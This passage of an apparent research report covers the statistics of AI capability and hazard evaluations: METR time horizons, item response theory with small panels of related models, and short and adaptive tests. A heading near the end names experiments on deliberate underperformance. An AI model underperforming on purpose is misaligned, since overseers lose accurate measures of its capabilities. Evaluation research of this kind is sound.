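Human completion times for the hardest tasks are likely to contain errors in both directions. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful human attempts. On long tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and the people who finished were probably faster than the others would have been, so these tasks look shorter than they are. But when times are noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates, which makes long tasks look longer than they are and inflates the time horizons of the best models. Overestimation is probably the bigger problem now, since most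 of the longest times are estimates and no longer come from successful attempts.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, its top model in March 2026, show how much depends on such choices.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours |
| Every failure on a task under 15 minutes changed to a success | about 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
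| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Oddly, better results produce a lower ability in the second row. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it. A flatter curve crosses 50% further to the right, where there are few tasks to correct it. This is the same problem as slips on easy items. The last row is lower mainly because of four public research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

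The noise correction is very uncertain. METR adds more random noise to the task lengths, observes how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It can't rule out any effect from zero to a 60% reduction in the horizon. Most of the alternative analyses give results within the published confidence interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

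A time horizon is therefore hard to use for a danger threshold set far above the tested range. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, and the model in the worked example should pass a 30-hour task more than a third of the time. A rule about month-long projects would rely entirely on extending the curve past the tested tasks.

Comparisons with human reliability are even more fragile. When Kwa and colleagues applied the time-horizon formula to their own human testers, whom they paid for up to eight hours per task, the testers' horizon was only about 1.5 hours. They think this is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded giving up early on a task and moving to the next one. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 444 billion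 minutes (*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*), but that would drop to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

### Difficulty levels in cyber tests

Some cyber evaluators group tasks into levels instead of timing them. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, does this. Irregular runs every task several times and plots the model's success rate at each level. The model's capability is the level at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen beforehand, such as 10%.

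A model's measured capability depends heavily on the success rate chosen as the threshold. Suppose a model succeeds in 100%, 90%, 55%, 20% and 5% of attempts at levels 1 to 5. Linear interpolation puts its capability at level 2.3 for a success rate of 80%, 3.1 for 50% and 4.7 for 10%. A low rate makes sense if an attacker can try many times without being noticed, because one success in ten attempts is then enough, but it makes less sense if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

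If a model has a 10% success rate on a level with ten tasks, it may solve each task a tenth of the time, or it may always solve one and never solve the other nine. The level's success rate can't distinguish these cases, even when measured over unlimited attempts. Repeated attempts would help an attacker only in the first case, so an evaluator needs results for each task as well as for each level.

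Using difficulty levels requires weaker assumptions than using human times. The levels only need to be in the right order, so the gap between levels 2 and 3 doesn't have to equal the gap between 3 and 4. The order is also easy to check. Irregular expects success rates to fall or stay the same as difficulty increases, so if several models do clearly better at level 4 than at level 3, the levels are in the wrong order for models, even if experts consider the order correct.

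### Expert baselines in biology

*ABC-Bench*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio, compared AI models with biologists on three computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. The biologists had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, along with at least one year of laboratory work with DNA and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, received $200 for each one they finished, and spent 175 hours in total. Each of the eight models attempted every task ten times.

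| Task | Experts | Mean expert score | Results of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments for assembly | 12 | 0.33 | Claude Opus 4.6 was perfect when it answered, but refused more than half the time |
| A dual-use task on the screening of DNA orders | 13 | 0.22 | The weakest results overall; three models always refused and a fourth nearly always did |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were perfect in all ten runs |

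The task with the lowest expert score was among the easiest for the best models. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues explain that the robot's programming interface and the laboratory protocol are publicly documented, so models can draw on published knowledge. The screening task has no published protocol, and the models did worst on it. An evaluator who estimated difficulty from expert scores would have rated these two tasks about equally hard.

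The expert scores can't reliably rank the three tasks, though. The highest and lowest means have margins of ±0.12 and ±0.09. If these are standard errors, the 0.13 difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.15. The time limit may also have lowered all three scores, since the experts spent an average of 4.9 of the five hours allowed, counting two incomplete submissions that the team excluded.

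The conditions of the test also affect its difficulty. The team had a person use OpenAI's o4-mini-high to run a real robot, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than in the simulated version of the task. In the laboratory, the person passed every error message back to the model until its program ran, whereas in the simulation the model often didn't check its own work thoroughly. The team corrected the experts' simple syntax errors before scoring.

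Expert baselines are more useful for a whole test than for its individual items. The experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test is enough to show that the best models have passed expert level, but ranking the test's questions by expert success is much harder. If every question were equally hard, with a 22% chance of success for any expert, and three experts answered each one, all three would fail on 47% of the questions. Those questions would look impossible, while others would look easy by luck. SecureBio would need about 69 experts per question to measure each success rate with a standard error of five percentage points.

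### Comparing difficulty for people and for models

Comparing item difficulty for people and models directly requires measuring both on the same items. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* to see whether language models could replace students in pilot studies of new exam questions. They used 1,053 four-choice questions in reading, American history and economics, with existing records of students' answers, and 18 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

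For each question, the study recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option, averaged over four orderings of the options. It then adjusted each model's confidence to match the students' answers as closely as possible, so the results are a best case for agreement between models and students. If the same questions are hard for both, models should give the correct option a high probability on questions that most students answered correctly.

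The correlations between the models' confidence and how many students succeeded were modest. They were highest on a set of intermediate English reading questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across the 18 models. Even at 0.56, confidence accounts for only 31% of the variation in student success. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, several models were more confident on the questions that students found harder. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Säuberli and colleagues conclude that none of the models is reliable enough to replace students in a pilot test.

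The study is only indirect evidence about hazard tests, because it uses school questions and compares one model's confidence with the success of a group of students. An evaluator calibrating a hazard benchmark would instead compare human difficulty with the difficulty estimated from a panel of models.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, compared task difficulty for models with the time humans take. They fitted a 2PL to the results of many models on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, including Cybench, without using human times. On METR's tasks, the estimated difficulties correlated strongly with the logarithm of human time ($R^2 = 0.81$), and each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. This supports METR's decision to fix difficulty at $\ln t$, at least over a wide range of task lengths.

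They then used the same line to predict human times for Cybench's hacking challenges and compared the predictions with the time the first human team took to solve each challenge in competition. $R^2$ fell to 0.45, but 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. Both results are possible only if most of the challenges took people fairly similar amounts of time, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well the method would work on much harder challenges.

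Liu, Gala and colleagues also left out every Cybench challenge that no model solved. This was the right decision statistically, but it removes the challenges for which an evaluator most needs human times. The result supports using human time to order cyber tasks that some models can already do, but they didn't test whether the order holds for tasks that no model can do yet.

Some of the disagreement between people and models may be noise in the human times. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's data with a different item response model. A commenter on that analysis guesses that difficulty for models departs further from human time when the analysis includes tasks with estimated times. If so, better timing would raise the correlation between the two without any change in the models.

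Human difficulty predicts model difficulty much better for METR's tasks than for school questions. One reason is the range of difficulty, since METR's longest task takes about 100,000 times as long as its shortest. Another likely reason is that long tasks have more steps, and both people and models can fail at any of them. METR tried a curve that assumes failure can happen at any point during a task, and it predicted held-out results about as well as the logistic curve. A short factual question doesn't have many steps. It may be hard for a student because the fact is obscure, while a model trained on most of the internet can answer it easily. If this explanation is right, human difficulty should be a better guide for long agentic hazard tasks than for knowledge tests such as WMDP.

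### Rating what an item demands

The time people take to complete a task reflects several things that make it hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if every answer is right. The exercise takes longer than a single addition and has a lower success rate, but requires no more skill at arithmetic. Someone who gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass about 60% of such exercises.

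Their method, which *Nature* published in 2026, replaces the single difficulty value with ratings on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a written description and three example items for every level. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

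Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. Five people also rated a sample of items and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings of the same items had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, passed 62% of the 3,785 items used to estimate its knowledge of natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Like METR's horizon, the estimate doesn't depend on which other models are in the panel.

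The ratings also predicted well which items a model would pass, and on new tasks and benchmarks they did so better than trained language models that used the text of the items. This is stronger evidence than agreement between raters, because people and GPT-4o could agree on a scale that has nothing to do with why models fail.

Demand ratings could help show what WMDP measures. Ratings come from the items, so unlike multidimensional item response theory, they can separate reasoning from knowledge even when the two abilities rise together across models. They could show, for instance, that a chemistry question needs level 4 knowledge but only level 1 reasoning.

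None of the 18 scales measures hazard, however, and the scale for knowledge of natural science covers harmless and dangerous biology alike. The scales also put everything above level 5 into one "5+" category, so two items that differ greatly in difficulty for frontier models can get the same rating. This weakens the claim that the method avoids saturation. Zhou and colleagues say that evaluators could add items at levels 7 or 8 later, but evaluators would also need descriptions of those levels to rate the items consistently, and it is hard to describe demands that few people can meet.

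### Human difficulty as a starting value

Human difficulty is most useful as a provisional estimate for items that models haven't yet passed, which later answers can correct. Suppose an expert's time on a task suggests a difficulty of 3, with a standard error of 1, and the task's discrimination is 1.5. Five frontier models, each with an ability of 2, attempt it. If all five fail, combining their answers with the human estimate gives a difficulty of about 3.6. If all five pass, the combined estimate is about 1.2. The human estimate keeps the result reasonable when there is little evidence, but a handful of successes can outweigh it. This calculation assumes that the five results are independent, so it overstates the evidence from closely related models.

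Human difficulty is a poor basis for deciding which items to drop. An evaluator who removed every item that experts find easy would lose tasks like the one involving comments in ten files, which models failed almost every time. A more dangerous mistake is to assume that current models can't do a task because experts usually fail it. An evaluator might have assumed this about the robot task in ABC-Bench.

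When an item's difficulty differs between people and models, both measures are worth keeping. If a model nearly always passes a task that experts usually fail, it can do a step that a skilled person working alone often can't, which may matter for a decision about access to the model.

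## How reliable item statistics are with few, closely related models

Exam publishers usually calibrate their questions on thousands of people. FUSE's biology and chemistry test used twelve models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192, which is still few by comparison. With so few models, an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination can depend more on chance than on the item itself. Many of the models also come from the same developers, so a panel provides less evidence than its size suggests.

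### Errors in a small panel

The table shows approximate standard errors for two items, both with a true discrimination of 1. The calculation assumes that the models are unrelated and that their abilities are already known and follow a bell curve. Real errors would be larger.

| Models in the panel | Difficulty 0: error in discrimination | Difficulty 0: error in difficulty | Difficulty 2: error in discrimination | Difficulty 2: error in difficulty |
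|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
| 192 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

An evaluator with twelve models can't reliably distinguish an item discrimination of 1 from 0 or 2. The errors are larger for hard items, which separate frontier models, because few models in the panel have abilities near those items' difficulty.

As the invented matrix showed, an item that splits the panel perfectly has no finite slope estimate, and one that every model passes or fails has no finite difficulty estimate. Perfect splits happen by chance fairly often in a small panel. If twelve models have abilities spread evenly along a bell curve, an item with a difficulty of 0 and a true discrimination of 1.5 has about a 9% chance of splitting them perfectly. Even with a true discrimination of 0.5, the chance is 1.3%, so about 25 of 2,000 such items would look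 like perfect discriminators.

The software stops after a set number of steps and reports whatever value it has reached. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hit this limit on most of their eight benchmarks when they fitted a 2PL model without further constraints. Keeping the items with the highest slopes would then select many whose slopes were high by chance.

### The split-half check and how priors help

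Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much of this apparent discrimination was luck. They randomly split their models into two halves, fitted a 2PL to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, those items kept 28% and 38% of their discrimination in the second half, averaged over ten random splits. An AdvBench item with a discrimination of 5 in the first half would typically have had a discrimination of about 1.4 in the second.

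The team then added priors, and the figures rose to 68% and 76%. A prior is an assumption, made before looking at the answers, about which parameter values are plausible. The program multiplies the probability of the answers by the prior probability of the item's parameters, and chooses the parameters that make the product largest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept, which is the log-odds of success for a model of average ability.

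If an item splits the twelve models perfectly at an ability of 0, the probability of this result is 2% with a slope of 1.5 and 4% with a slope of 2. Steeper slopes raise the probability further, but the gains shrink as it approaches 100%. A log-normal prior with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale makes a slope of 2 only 0.4 times as plausible as a slope of 1.5. The doubled probability of the answers doesn't make up for this, and the best estimate is about 1.45 instead of infinity. With 192 perfectly split models, the same prior would give a slope of about 12, because the evidence would be much stronger.

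The prior on the intercept limits the difficulty estimate in the same way. An item of slope 1 that all twelve models pass would get a difficulty of about −3 if the prior's standard deviation is 2, and about −4 if it is 4. An evaluator can't learn from either number how easy the item really is. The same applies to an item that every model fails.

Part of the improvement from 28% to 68% comes from the priors themselves, which pull the slopes in both halves towards the same value. A prior strong enough to make every slope equal would give 100% retention but no information about the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the distribution of parameters unchanged, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

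*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports strong agreement between two halves of a panel for 2PL and 3PL models fitted with priors. That check covered the parameters in general, not specifically the 25 steepest items, whose estimates are most likely to be due to chance. The paper also compared translations of the same mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Under the 1PL, the difficulty rankings in different languages had an average correlation of only about 0.5. An item's difficulty may therefore change when an evaluator presents it differently, even if the two halves of a panel agree.

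### What simulations add

With real models, nobody knows the true item parameters, so a split-half check can show only that two estimates agree. In a simulation, researchers choose the true values, generate answers from them, and see whether the software recovers the values.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, did this across 18,000 conditions. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used language model benchmarks and generated response matrices under three common item response models. They then compared four estimation methods:

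- marginal maximum likelihood, the common method described earlier
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters and is usually slow
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- a neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator, the approach that *Lost in Benchmarks?* proposes under the name PSN-IRT

Classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators can finish, but they may give unreliable item statistics and model rankings when the panel of models is small or the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. Hazard benchmarks can combine a large question set with a small panel, since WMDP has thousands of questions and few evaluators have hundreds of models to test. An evaluator therefore can't assume the estimates are sound just because the software ran successfully.

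The usual software assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, but a panel of AI models can easily consist of a cluster of small or old models, a cluster of frontier models and little in between. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) compared a more flexible method with two standard ones. All three recovered item parameters about equally well when abilities followed a bell curve, but the flexible method was clearly better when abilities formed clusters or had many extreme values.

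Evaluators can also collect more data from each model. If twelve models each attempt an item twenty times, a perfect split becomes less likely, because models near the item's difficulty will pass on some attempts and fail on others. If the 2PL held exactly, the standard error of the discrimination would fall from 0.76 to 0.17. However, repeated attempts don't average out a model's peculiarities, such as a specific gap in its knowledge, because they affect every attempt. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) develops a similar idea, using the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer as well as right-or-wrong scores to calibrate items. Evaluators can get those probabilities from open-weight models, but many commercial services don't provide them.

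### Related models

Calibration software treats each model as a separate piece of evidence, but models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some are versions of the same base model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. Their results on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. The paper calculates that the 17 models are worth fewer than three independent voters.

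That figure exaggerates the problem for item response theory. Two unrelated models will both tend to pass easy questions and fail hard ones, and the difficulty parameters already explain the resulting correlation. The correlation that matters for calibration is the one that remains after accounting for ability and difficulty. The gap between 0.67 and 0.53 is better evidence of this remaining correlation, since question difficulty affects both kinds of pairs.

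When model families are big, even a small remaining correlation greatly reduces how much information a panel provides. Of the 192 models in the panel of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 are Alibaba's Qwen models, and seven developers account for 122. If any two models from the same developer had a remaining correlation of 0.1 on an item, the 192 models would provide about as much information on the item's difficulty as 81 unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.3, that number would fall to about 38.

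A random split-half check won't reveal this, because both halves contain Qwen models. If the Qwen models all learned a particular question in training, it will look easy in both halves.

Removing near-duplicates from a panel may not be enough, because capable models from different developers also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-choice questions, models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models, even after controlling for these factors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation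 of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Researchers disagree about how much belonging to the same family affects whether models make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The second result involves very few models, and both studies used tasks unlike a hazard test. Still, an evaluator who wants a varied panel should measure how similar the models' errors are instead of counting developers.

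A direct test of reliability is to leave out one developer's models at a time and recalculate the item statistics. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) did this with 122 models and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Pass rates and item-total correlations stayed relatively stable. This is reassuring for simple statistics in a fairly large panel, but it may not extend to fitted slopes, which are more fragile than item-total correlations, or to a twelve-model panel, where one developer would make up a much larger share of the models.

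### Items that share a scenario

Items can depend on each other too. Suppose ten tasks in a cyber benchmark take place on the same simulated network, and some models can't work out how to log in. Those models will fail all ten tasks for the same reason. If the ten results have an average correlation of 0.3 after accounting for ability, they provide only as much information as 2.7 independent tasks. The fitted discriminations may also be too high, because the program can treat the shared login problem as a difference in general ability. One solution is to combine the ten tasks into a single item scored from 0 to 10.

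The shared feature is sometimes less obvious. The paper on item-level data analysed reasoning puzzles from bAbI, an older benchmark, in which a model has to deduce which animal another animal fears. The puzzles should all test deduction, but they formed three groups that matched the correct answer almost perfectly. For example, nearly all the puzzles with the answer "wolf" were in one group, and all the "sheep" puzzles were in another. Part of the difference between models therefore came from a tendency to name certain animals.

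Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, think such dependence is very common because of how people write benchmarks. A benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question, and the same people or process produce all the wordings, so a model that handles that style badly will lose points throughout the test. Jo and Wilson suggest testing several wordings of each question and treating the results as a cluster when calculating uncertainty. This needs care on a hazard benchmark, because a more explicit wording might make the model refuse, which would change the results for reasons other than style.

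### When the models or the test change

Newer models may find some items easier relative to the others because those items have leaked into training data or because developers have started training models on that kind of task.

A few leaked items can distort a comparison between model generations. Suppose an evaluator uses 20 old items, all of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, to put new models on the old scale. A new model with a true ability of 0 should pass about ten. If it has memorised five of the items, it will pass about 12.5 on average, which would put its estimated ability at about 0.5. The evaluator can look for leaks by checking whether a few items have become much easier while the rest have kept their relative difficulties.

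Changing the test can also stretch the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the time horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its task set. If one system had twice the horizon of another on the old version, it would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. Subtracting a constant, the usual correction for a shifted scale, wouldn't fix this.

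With only seven systems, the size of the stretch is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the slope between the two logarithmic scales runs from 1.02 to 1.39, where 1 would mean no stretch. Costa calculates that a comparison of this kind would need about 31 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% stretch. He recommends choosing the common systems to cover the earlier range of scores and several model families. For a danger threshold near the top of the scale, some of those systems would need to be strong.

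### Treating the questions as a sample

A mixed model avoids some of these difficulties by making assumptions about the questions instead of the panel. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, present this approach in NIST AI 800-3, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its simplest form, a mixed model for a benchmark is

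$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m + u_q, \qquad u_q \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of AI model $m$ and $u_q$ is the easiness of question $q$. This is Rasch's 1PL with $u_q = -b$, except that the easiness values come from a bell curve, and the program estimates its spread, $\sigma$, from the data. A bell curve for the questions suits AI benchmarks better than one for the models, since benchmarks often have hundreds of questions and only a few models. The curve also works like a prior, so a question that every model passes still gets a finite difficulty. But like FUSE's formula, this simple version can't show which questions separate models most sharply.

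Keller and colleagues also distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the set. If a model always passes 60 of 100 questions and always fails the other 40, its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with no uncertainty. The estimate of its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, because a different hundred questions could have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that one has higher generalized accuracy remains weak.

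Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure for judging how dangerous a model is, since an attacker won't ask only the benchmark's questions. It is harder to say which population those questions represent. WMDP, for example, is at best a sample of the questions that were safe to publish, and narrowing the confidence interval doesn't make it representative of what an attacker needs to know.

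The team used mixed-effects models to analyze the results of 22 frontier language models on three general benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. NIST's summary, *New Report*, suggests that models and people may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

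Mixed-effects models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. They were more consistent on each table problem, but the table problems varied more in difficulty. On a hazard benchmark, the pattern seen in the table problems would mean that repeated attempts help an attacker less.

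Mixed models give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do, but only if their extra assumptions are right. A simple average is safer when question difficulty clearly doesn't follow a bell curve, for instance when half the questions are trivial and half are nearly impossible.

### The choice of formula as a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson object that evaluators often choose a formula without saying what they mean by capability. A plain average treats capability as the share of questions a model gets right. The 2PL treats it as a hidden quantity that some questions measure better than others, so models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates. In their tests of seven small open models, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two language tasks but a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions.

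Small panels make this objection stronger, because the 2PL's item weights may be mostly noise. Suppose a test has 20 items of difficulty 0, all with a true discrimination of 1, but estimates from a small panel wrongly put half of them at 2 and the other half at 0.5. One model passes seven of the items estimated at 2 and three of the others, and a second model does the reverse. Both pass ten items and should get the same score, but the 2PL puts them about 0.6 logits apart. With very few models, an evaluator may do better to fix all the discriminations at the same value, as FUSE did.

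Other theories of capability may suit some hazards better than either an average or a single ability. Jo and Wilson describe statistical models that represent capability as a set of separate skills. In one version, a test-taker needs every required skill to pass an item, much as one failed step ruins a laboratory protocol. In another, any one of the skills is enough, as when a network has several ways in. However, someone has to specify which skills each item needs, and a mistake there can change the conclusions. When Jo and Wilson added general world knowledge to the skills, their estimates of the tested models' social reasoning rose markedly, even though the answers were the same.

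The choice of formula often matters little for rankings. In Jo and Wilson's study, averages and item response theory put the models in broadly the same order. The choice matters more when a decision depends on whether an estimated ability is above a threshold. Jo and Wilson recommend stating the chosen theory of capability and repeating the analysis under other plausible ones. If a model is above the threshold under one formula and below it under another, the evaluator can't settle the question from the answers alone.

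### Secret items and shared results

The most direct way to get a larger panel is to combine the results of several evaluators. The paper on item-level data argues that everyone who publishes benchmark scores should also release the questions, the models' responses, the test conditions and the score on each item. Its team built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Evaluators already have the responses after running a test, so sharing them mostly involves converting and checking files.

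One objection to publishing questions is that they end up in training data. The paper argues that developers can filter out known questions more easily than unknown ones, and that evaluators could hold some questions back, share them only with verified researchers, or publish everything after a delay.

The contents of a hazard benchmark may also help an attacker. Delaying their release doesn't solve this, since instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous don't become safe after two years. Models' responses may be more dangerous to release than the questions, because a correct answer from a strong model could contain what the question writer avoided publishing.

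A table of ones and zeros with numbered items and no text would be much safer to share than one that includes the item text. Researchers could use it to estimate difficulties, measure how closely related the models are, and check whether the same items separate models in different panels. Verified researchers might also get broad topic labels and each item's scenario number, which they would need in order to check for dependence between items. If evaluators recorded refusals separately instead of entering them as zeros, others could choose how to score them.

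Evaluators could also test many developers' models on one set of secret biology questions under the same conditions, which would give a larger panel of models and consistent treatment of refusals. NIST announced a similar programme in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though it isn't specific to hazards. It tests models on datasets their developers can't see. Outside experts can contribute a dataset, and NIST runs leading models on it and reports how they compare.

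Keeping the questions secret would still limit error checking. An outside researcher could notice that strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, but only someone with access to the question could check whether the answer key is wrong.

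## Experiments on shorter tests and on deliberate underperformance

A full benchmark run can be slow and expensive, especially when the items are agentic tasks, and most items provide little information about any one model. Several teams have therefore tried to cut benchmarks to a small share of their items. Using item statistics to choose which items to keep helped in many of these experiments, but choosing at random often worked nearly as well and sometimes better.

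### A procedure for pruning

An evaluator who wants a shorter test can proceed in five steps.

1. Repair faulty items, and remove those that nobody can repair.
2. Decide which range of ability the test has to measure, such as the region around a danger threshold or the abilities of the newest models.
3. Rank the items by the information they provide in that range.
4. Set a quota for each topic that matters to the threat, and fill it with the most informative items on that topic.
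5. Check on held-out models whether the short set does better than random sets of the same size.

None of the experiments below followed all five steps, so the evidence for the procedure comes from several of them.

Repairs come before ranking because a miskeyed item usually gets a low fitted discrimination and would otherwise be deleted before anyone checked the key. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many low-discrimination items in general benchmarks were mislabelled. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) develops an indicator for finding such items and compares it with separately assigned labels on 20,986 multiple-choice items. Its panel of 114 models excludes near-duplicates, a sensible precaution when using models' answers to flag faulty items.

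*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, by Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, tests two ways of ranking items. The first sums each item's information over all the models in the panel and keeps the items with the highest totals. The second builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors.

The second method chooses items one at a time and stops adding items for models that the set already measures well. Raising a model's total information from 1 to 2 lowers its standard error from 1.00 to 0.71, while raising it from 10 to 11 lowers it only from 0.32 to 0.30. On a benchmark of 1,000 human-written attempts to provoke harmful replies, 51 items chosen by simple totals gave a ranking of held-out models that correlated at 0.68 with the full benchmark's ranking, compared with 0.78 for random items and 0.87 for items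 chosen one at a time.

### Adaptive testing

A fixed short test gives every model the same items, while adaptive testing chooses them separately for each model. An adaptive test starts with a guess at the model's ability, usually the panel's average, and gives the most informative item at that level. It scores the answer, updates the ability estimate, and picks the most informative remaining item. It stops after a set number of items or once the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough.

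Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1.5, and the program starts with a normal prior on ability with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model passes an item of difficulty 0, which raises its ability estimate to 0.49. It then passes an item of difficulty 0.5, and the estimate rises to 0.87. When it fails an item of difficulty 0.9, the estimate drops to 0.58, so the program next picks an item with a difficulty near 0.58.

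Adaptive testing is most useful when the models differ widely. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run with 50 checkpoints on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The most informative items were very easy at the start of the run and very hard at the end, so no fixed short list would have suited the whole run. They also tested how well a partly trained model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With ten adaptive items, the prediction was off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for ten items that an older method had chosen as representative. With 100 items, adaptive testing was off by 8.7 places. The method from *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which uses item response theory to choose a fixed set, was off by 9.8. Frontier models differ much less than the checkpoints of a training run, so the gain for them should be smaller.

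### Short tests of refusal and truthfulness

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of chosen items with random ones. They split their 192 models at random 20 times, each time calibrating the items of eight benchmarks on 75% of the models and holding out the rest. For each test length, they also drew 100 random sets of items. Each random set had as many items from each benchmark as the chosen set, and they used the same regression to convert short-test results into full scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing the items.

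They first built three fixed tests of 25 items each to measure the three abilities that accounted for 77% of the variation in the models' results across the benchmarks. The table gives the typical error of the estimated score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation with the full benchmarks.

| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
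|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items did better each time, but for contextual harm the difference is negligible.

Adaptive testing had a larger advantage over random selection when the test was very short. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. At 25 items the advantage was 4–21%, and by 50 items random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over all eight, 25 adaptive items had 22% less error than 25 random ones, and random selection needed about 55 items to match that accuracy.

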